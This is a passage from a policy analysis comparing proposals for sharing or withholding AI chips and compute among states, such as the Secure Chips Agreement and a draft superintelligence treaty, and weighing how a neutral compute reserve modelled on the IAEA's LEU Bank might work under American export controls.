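O'Keefe also worries that a state could collect chips and model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them. A state that defects would still have the chips in its own data centres and its copies of the weights. Hosted access, meaning the use of models or chips in someone else's data centre, lasts only as long as the host allows, so it is the safest benefit to give but the riskiest for the recipient to depend on. O'Keefe thinks the plan's viability may depend on finding benefits that strengthen the recipient but are robust to its defection.

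### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield (2024) proposes a narrower exchange in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, posted online in July 2025. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", participating countries would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states with approved regulation of frontier AI.

An International AI Agency would develop the safeguards and help monitor compliance. To qualify, a state would align its own rules with the safeguards and track its advanced chips. Those rules could eventually require risk assessments before the largest training runs, protection against theft, audits of data centres and independent tests before release. The exporting countries would refuse to sell chips to a state that did not comply and could resume sales once it did.

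Belfield takes the model from Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which makes IAEA safeguards a condition of nuclear exports. The fuel bank serves a different purpose, supplying states that exporters have cut off.

A qualifying state receives only permission to buy chips. It must still pay for them and find a company with chips to sell, and it has no reserve to draw on. Losing the permission would hurt quickly because, as Belfield notes, chips are hard to stockpile. Exporters might even be able to restrict the use of chips they had already delivered. One hardware feature under discussion would make each chip slow down or stop unless its digital certificate was regularly renewed. The feature is meant to disable smuggled chips, but whoever issued the certificates could also use it against a lawful buyer.

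Regulation is the condition in Belfield's proposal too. Its agency would promote frontier AI and check that developers build it safely and securely. The agreement would leave most trade in chips alone, since it would control only about one in 400,000 chips.

Belfield concedes that the agreement could encourage smuggling and that, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it could seem to divide the world unfairly. Large importers without rules for frontier AI, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, might resent it, and China might see it as another hostile measure. Belfield answers that existing export controls already deny China advanced chips, and that the agreement would at least give it a way to regain access. This answer is weaker for a state that can already buy the chips it wants, because the agreement would only add a condition to its purchases.

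### Offers to states that abstain

Dennis and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, survey what frontier states could share: computing power and other resources, access to finished systems, or money. Several of the exchanges they describe tie these benefits to safety standards, as O'Keefe's does. One goes further, in that frontier states could promise other states a share of their financial gains and useful technology so that those states do not pursue risky AI development of their own. This comes close to the nuclear offers that required states to renounce enrichment, but Dennis and colleagues present it only as an option and do not set out quantities or rules for ending the arrangement.

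Whether a state should accept such an offer depends heavily on how much it trusts the promise. Suppose a national frontier programme would cost 20 units and have a one-in-ten chance of winning a prize worth 300. Its expected net gain is 10. Shared benefits worth 30 would be the better choice only if the state thought the chance of receiving them was more than one in three. Even this calculation makes the offer look better than it is, because a state that closed its programme and then lost the benefits would have neither.

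Dennis and colleagues likewise warn that if frontier states went back on their commitments, recipients that had planned around them could end up more vulnerable than before. Strict conditions, such as a ban on competing models or a requirement to use the provider's cloud service, could also prevent a recipient from ever becoming independent. Cloud computing appeals to providers partly because they can adjust or withdraw it as needed.

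Sharing AI technology could also start the race it is meant to prevent. Dennis and colleagues cite theoretical work by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which better technology narrows a lagging state's disadvantage and so gives it a reason to compete. Giving states access to finished models would probably carry less of this risk than sharing chips or training methods, which a state could use directly in its own programme.

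*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, also lists shared resources as a way to attract states that are not at the forefront of AI. It describes a penalty for staying out as well. To be certified, a state would have to restrict its trade in AI products with uncertified states.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. The United States and China would lead a coalition in which every member, including those two, renounces superintelligence, defined in the draft as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

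The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps developers count to measure a run's size. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times that many, so the treaty would halt frontier development as it stood when they wrote. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

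Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Smaller clusters could stay outside because even 16 H100s, which perform about 10<sup>22</sup> operations in a week, would need about two years to reach the ban's threshold.

In return, members could keep using existing AI and could own and run large numbers of chips under supervision. Non-members would get neither the chips nor the equipment to make them. Scher and colleagues suggest encouraging states to join with benefits such as security and "access to AI infrastructure for allowed use", though this is not a guarantee of supply.

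The leading states would stop too, so the treaty avoids one complaint about the nuclear order, that a few countries forbid others from doing what they do themselves. But it gives the United States and China a different privilege. A technical body would have to approve every transfer of AI chips, and either country could veto its decisions and so block a shipment to another member. At the LEU Bank, by contrast, governments do not vote on withdrawals.

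| Proposal | What a state accepts | What it receives | Who can withdraw it | Strength of the promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Collaborative | possibly regulation or limits on military AI | AI systems and help in using them | not settled | no guarantee |
| Chips for Peace | regulation of frontier AI and export controls | a choice of shared benefits | the members, by expulsion | a duty to share, with no fixed amount |
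| Secure Chips Agreement | approved regulation and tracking of chips | access to the market for advanced chips | exporting states | permission to buy |
| Sharing with non-frontier states | no risky AI development of its own | money or technology | frontier states | a promise without set terms |
| Superintelligence treaty | no frontier training, and monitoring of chips | supervised chips and continued use of existing AI | the United States or China, by vetoing transfers | an inducement, no guarantee |

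### The case for building frontier AI together

In every one of these proposals where it is clear who can withdraw access, other states hold that power. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, consider such dependence too dangerous to accept. (This is Adrien Abecassis, not the David Abecassis who co-wrote the draft treaty.) Their memo, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, addresses "AI bridge powers", countries with considerable talent and computing resources but too little of either to sustain frontier development alone. By their figures, the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%.

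They argue that such countries must choose between dependency and weakness. If a country adopts American or Chinese systems, the supplier's government could copy sensitive data, hold back the best models, or threaten to degrade or cut off the service. If it limits its use of foreign AI to avoid these risks, it may fall behind in productivity, science and military strength.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reduce the dependency but do not end it. Some carry restrictive licences, and frontier states may block the release of stronger ones on security grounds. Separate national projects would be expensive and probably stay behind the frontier.

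Abecassis and colleagues therefore propose that bridge powers pool their computing power, researchers and data to train frontier models. They project that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of a leading computing cluster from $3 billion to about $21 billion. A group could afford this even if no single member could. Members would contribute money, equipment or staff and gain guaranteed access to the resulting models. Because the members' interests differ, no single government could easily withhold the technology from the rest.

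*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) had already proposed a joint project that would distribute the benefits of its research equitably among member states. That project's main aim was to reduce the risks of advanced AI, whereas Abecassis and colleagues put sovereignty first.

Abecassis and colleagues give mixed evidence that the partnership could reach the frontier. They point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This is a count of possible recruits, since it includes people who left for American laboratories and may not want to return. They also expect existing and planned data centres to be enough for frontier models within a few years, but they acknowledge that keeping up would probably take far more investment.

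Hardware is the harder problem. Abecassis and colleagues say in their notes that sufficient computing power means, in practice, American-produced chips, and that their plan assumes continued access to them. The partnership would therefore replace dependence on foreign models with dependence on foreign chips. That would still be an improvement, because a provider can switch off a hosted model at once, while installed chips normally keep working. The improvement would be smaller if exporters built the certificates that Belfield describes into the chips. Even without the certificates, the partnership would need new chips for each generation of models.

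Bridge powers have some leverage, since American chip companies depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. Belfield considers a project in which America's allies combine this supply chain with British and Canadian talent and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. But Belfield ranks it well below an American-led project that includes those allies. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for defence, which Washington could threaten to withdraw.

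Joint development is also hard to combine with abstention, because it would add another frontier developer. The partnership could buy chips under the Secure Chips Agreement if its members' regulation passed inspection, but the superintelligence treaty would bar it from training any frontier model.

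## What a reserve of computing power would need to work

None of these proposals reserves computing power for a state whose supply has failed, the way the LEU Bank reserves uranium. Such a reserve would need a counterpart to each part of the bank, and some parts apply to compute much better than others.

### What corresponds to the uranium

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) compares making an AI model with enriching uranium. Mining and processing turn ore into yellowcake, a uranium concentrate, which is then enriched into reactor fuel or bomb material. Factories turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train models below or above some level of capability. Both processes are slow and expensive, and their products have peaceful and harmful uses. Chips are easier to control in one way, because some steps in their production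 depend on a single company, while between six and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

Sastry and colleagues say in a footnote that the comparison between chips and uranium is inexact, because chips do the processing and data is what they process. A chip is therefore more like a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, and a data centre is more like an enrichment plant. This distinction matters a great deal when designing a reserve, though it matters little for tracking chips. The LEU Bank supplies fuel so that states do not need centrifuges. A bank that shipped chips would be supplying the equivalent of centrifuges, and a state that received enough chips could train a frontier model.

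A finished model or computing time might also play the part of the fuel. A reactor uses up its fuel, but a state can copy a model and run it indefinitely. Sastry and colleagues find no nuclear parallel to the release of a model's weights. Knowing how to design a bomb has often not been enough to build one, whereas a person with moderate expertise and a copy of the weights can skip the training. A state does use up computing time, but nobody can store it, because an hour in which a chip stands idle is lost. A compute reserve therefore has to consist of chips, which can do more than the recipient may need, or of a claim on chips that someone else keeps running.

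### A stock that ages

Low-enriched uranium can be stored in cylinders for many years, but chips are hard to stockpile because, as Belfield argues, new generations can make them outdated within years or even months.

Suppose a reserve could carry out a fraction *f* of a frontier training run today, and the compute used in such runs grows *g*-fold a year. If nobody adds to the reserve, after *t* years it can carry out *f*/*g*<sup>*t*</sup> of a frontier run. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of estimates from a research group that tracks the industry, *g* has been about 5 since 2020. At that rate, a reserve that could carry out one full run today could do a fifth of one next year and less than 1% of one in three years. The real decline would be somewhat slower, because part of the growth comes from longer training runs, and the reserve's users could also train for longer.

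To keep up, the reserve would have to more than triple its spending on chips every year, because its capacity would have to grow fivefold a year while the performance that a dollar buys grows by only 49%.

A budget the size of the LEU Bank's would buy little computing power by the standards of frontier AI. The bank's donors gave about $150 million, which at 2025 prices would have bought around 4,800 Nvidia H100 chips, with nothing left for buildings or power. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, about 300 times as much. Epoch AI estimates that training the model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The 4,800 chips would need more than three years at full speed to do the same. If the present trend continued, frontier training runs would by then be over a hundred times larger.

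The outlook is much better for a state that only wants to run AI. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Some of that decline comes from cheaper chips, which would not help a reserve that already owns its chips. Excluding the 49% annual gain in chip performance per dollar leaves roughly a ninefold annual improvement from better models, better software and lower prices.

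| Years from now | Share of a frontier training run | Work at today's level of capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 20% | about 9 times as much |
| 2 | 4% | about 76 times as much |
| 3 | 0.8% | about 660 times as much |

The last column gives an upper limit, because part of the fall in prices may reflect thinner profit margins and new models may run poorly on old chips. Most of the gain depends on newer models, so a reserve that could not obtain them would keep doing roughly the same work as on its first day.

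A guarantee therefore has to specify which of the two it covers. Running models as good as today's best for a fixed number of people would become cheaper each year, while providing a fixed share of the frontier would soon become unaffordable. The cheaper guarantee would suit a government that wants AI for its hospitals and schools. It would do little for one that fears falling behind its rivals in science or military power, because those rivals would be using newer systems. Such a government has the strongest reason to start a frontier programme, so the cheaper guarantee is less likely than the other to deter these programmes.

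Idle chips, unlike stored uranium, are also costly. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a 100-megawatt data centre with recent Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month when it starts running at full capacity. A sensible reserve would rent out its chips and reclaim them when an eligible state needed them. It would need to find customers who accept interruptions in return for a lower price.

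### Delivered chips, neutral reserves and hosted access

A reserve could ship chips to a state, let it use chips that a neutral body holds abroad, or pay for its hosted access to a company's models.

| Form | Who can cut it off | What a defecting state keeps | Misuse it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips delivered to the state | nobody at once, though exporters can stop replacements | the chips and any models trained on them | any use, including frontier training and resale |
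| Chips held abroad by a neutral body | the neutral body, the host country, and exporters when the chips need replacing | its results and any models it has copied out | training or harmful uses that the operator misses |
| Hosted access to a company's models | the company and its government | the models' outputs | harmful requests that pass the company's filters |

Delivering chips gives the recipient the most security, but it gives everyone else the least. The chips also may not help quickly if the recipient has nowhere to run them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a data centre takes about two years to go from approval to running chips in the United States, and two to three years in most of the countries they studied. Until it had a suitable building, a state could not use the chips, just as a state that received uranium hexafluoride could not use it without someone to make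 it into fuel.

Chips can also go missing after delivery. Inspectors can detect and measure uranium by its radioactivity, but Sastry and colleagues note that chips emit none, which makes them harder for customs officers to find. Stewart (2026) writes in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Remote switches built into the chips would reduce this risk, but they would make delivered chips almost as easy to cut off as hosted access.

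A neutral reserve is the closest match to the arrangement at Öskemen, but a large difference is that uranium leaves the bank when a state draws on it, while a state's computing would stay inside the reserve for as long as the state needed help. The host could stop that computing by cutting off the electricity or the network connection, without seizing any chips. A host agreement would have to guarantee power and network access, as well as the protection from seizure that Kazakhstan gave the IAEA. Spreading the chips over several countries would make the reserve less dependent on any one host. The reserve would also need AI models, either open-weight ones or copies that a developer had licensed for the purpose.

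Hosted access is the quickest to start and the easiest to police, since the company can refuse dangerous requests. But it is a weak assurance, because the company and government that interrupted the service may be the same ones promising to restore it. A stand-by contract with a provider in another country would help, just as the British fuel guarantee allows for a second supplier.

The best compromise is probably a neutral reserve that runs models for its users but does not let them train their own. States could then use AI without gaining the means to produce frontier systems, much as a fuel bank supplies enriched uranium without providing the technology to enrich it.

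### Who would have to consent

All three forms now depend heavily on the United States government. It applies its export controls to advanced chips made abroad with American technology, so buying them from a Taiwanese factory does not avoid American law. Its export policy has also changed several times in two years.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explains that it divided the world into three groups. Close allies faced almost no restrictions, and arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia remained barred. Each country in the large middle group could receive up to the equivalent of 50,000 H100s from 2025 to 2027, or twice that if its government signed an agreement with Washington. Companies there could also buy about 1,700 H100 equivalents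 a year without a licence. The rule left some partners, including Israel, Poland and Switzerland, out of the favoured group.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind it, according to the law firm Pillsbury. That same month the Trump administration announced a deal to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, as CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) records. One year's imports would be ten times what the rule had allowed a middle-group country over three years.

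The rule's formal status was unresolved until 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinded it and introduced new controls. The bureau, which runs American export controls, now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, which it considers likely routes for diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. A Malaysian company therefore needs a licence to install chips that an American cloud provider can install nearby without one, which pushes Malaysia towards hosted access.

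The new rule also covers remote use. Data centres anywhere in the world need a licence to provide significant computing power to companies based in arms-embargoed countries or Macau. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold, which works out at roughly 760 H100s by rated performance. A data centre that takes on such customers after receiving its chips also needs a licence. A neutral reserve could therefore open with American approval and need it again when a new member applied for help, which is very close to a consent right over uranium.

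Diplomacy can also affect when the United States acts. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) covers Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. President Trump suggested that his Commerce Secretary might have delayed restrictions on the company to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing.

The IAEA could look for uranium whose sellers attached no conflicting conditions. A buyer of advanced American-designed chips cannot do the same, because the seller has no power to waive its government's controls. A reserve of these chips would therefore need the United States to commit, before any crisis, to let it serve every state that met published criteria. Russia did something similar at Angarsk when it agreed in advance to issue the export licences. The American commitment would also have to cover replacements, repairs,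 software updates and new users. An ordinary export licence would be too weak, because the government could revoke it. A treaty would be harder to abandon, though a determined administration could still break it.

Governments other than the United States could also have a veto. Belfield lists Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea as the other places where the companies that dominate advanced chip production are based, and each could restrict its part of the supply. Buying some Chinese chips would make the reserve less dependent on Washington, but those purchases would need Beijing's consent. Whoever sold the chips, no government should hold the only key to any remote switch built into them.

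### When supply has failed

The LEU Bank can exclude shortages with commercial causes because a customer can normally buy the uranium it needs, which makes a political refusal easy to recognize. Chips, however, are scarce for nearly everyone. An overview updated in November 2026 and listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes demand as still outstripping supply. A reserve open to every state that could not buy enough chips would run out almost immediately. But if the reserve dismissed every delay as commercial, a government could pass off a political refusal as a long wait for delivery.

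A workable test would first require that a government had refused or revoked an export licence, or ordered a provider to end a service. Because licensing can be very slow, the test would need a deadline after which an unanswered application counted as refused. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the Biden administration took months to help broker one deal between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. The test would also need to measure how much computing the claimant state had lost. This is harder than measuring lost fuel, because a reactor takes a known quantity but a government can always find a use for more computing. The reserve could limit a claim to what the state had used over the previous year, although newcomers would then receive little.

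Some cases would remain hard to judge. A rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 barred exporters of certain chips to China from diverting factory capacity from American customers, and capped shipments to China and Macau at half of those to customers in the United States. If Washington attached similar conditions to exports elsewhere, a foreign buyer's order might be delayed behind American orders even though no official had refused it. That should count as a political interruption, but proving it would require access to the seller's order book.

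A compute reserve would also need an independent inspectorate to decide whether a security concern disqualifies a state, and none exists for chips. At the LEU Bank, the IAEA's own safeguards findings settle that question. American officials cited the risk of diversion when they restricted Malaysia and the other four countries. If an exporter's suspicion were enough to disqualify a state, any exporter could defeat the guarantee by voicing a suspicion.

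Several states could also need help at the same time. The November rule imposed new requirements on five countries on the same day, and a small reserve could not replace the imports of all five. Epoch AI thinks the leading AI companies could take a much larger share of the world's computing power within a few years, which may worsen the shortage for other buyers. The reserve would need to set rationing rules before anyone applied, perhaps putting hospitals and other essential services first.

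### Checking that a state does not train frontier models

Inspectors can tell reactor fuel from bomb material by measuring the share of uranium-235, but they have no similar test for whether a chip is used to train models or run them, because the same chip does both. Outsiders can only estimate how even large American developers use their computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five companies use for research, training and running models.

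The simplest check is to count a state's chips and confirm that it has too few for a frontier training run. Belfield suggests a registry that could begin with reports from six companies, backed by random audits. Sending a chip a coded challenge and timing the reply could verify its location, since the reply would arrive slightly late if the chip had been moved far away.

But a number of chips that is safe now will become unsafe as training gets more efficient. CNAS cites research finding that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability halves every eight months. At that rate, a cluster with a hundredth of the compute needed to match today's best model could match it in about four and a half years. The limit could remain fixed or even rise if abstention means staying well behind the frontier. But if it means never building a system with certain dangerous abilities, the limit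 would have to keep falling, and states would have to give up chips they already used for ordinary services.

Another approach is to limit how fast chips can exchange data with each other. Frontier training links thousands of chips into one system, while many ordinary uses need only small groups. Belfield notes that exporters could sell chips limited in this way to states that would not receive normal ones. These chips are the closest equivalent to low-enriched uranium because they are useful for peaceful purposes and hard to use for the forbidden one. They would be a weaker safeguard if developers learned to train large models over slow connections.

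Inspectors could also monitor how a state uses its chips. In one scheme that Belfield describes, an auditor sends challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip being used for an undeclared training run fails to respond in time. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. This protects secrets, but a chip being used to answer questions from the public might also fail to respond in time. To tell the two uses apart, the auditor would need more information about the work, and Sastry and colleagues think that, with current techniques, such monitoring is probably too intrusive for an international agreement.

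A neutral reserve could avoid part of the problem by giving its users finished models but no direct control of the chips. Its operator would then know that nobody was training a frontier model there, but not what a state was doing with chips it owned elsewhere or rented in another country. A comprehensive safeguards agreement covers all of a state's nuclear material, and verifying a promise not to train frontier models would require similar coverage of the state's chips, including those it used through foreign cloud companies. Even that would miss a state that stole or copied a frontier model's weights, because it wouldn't need to train the model.
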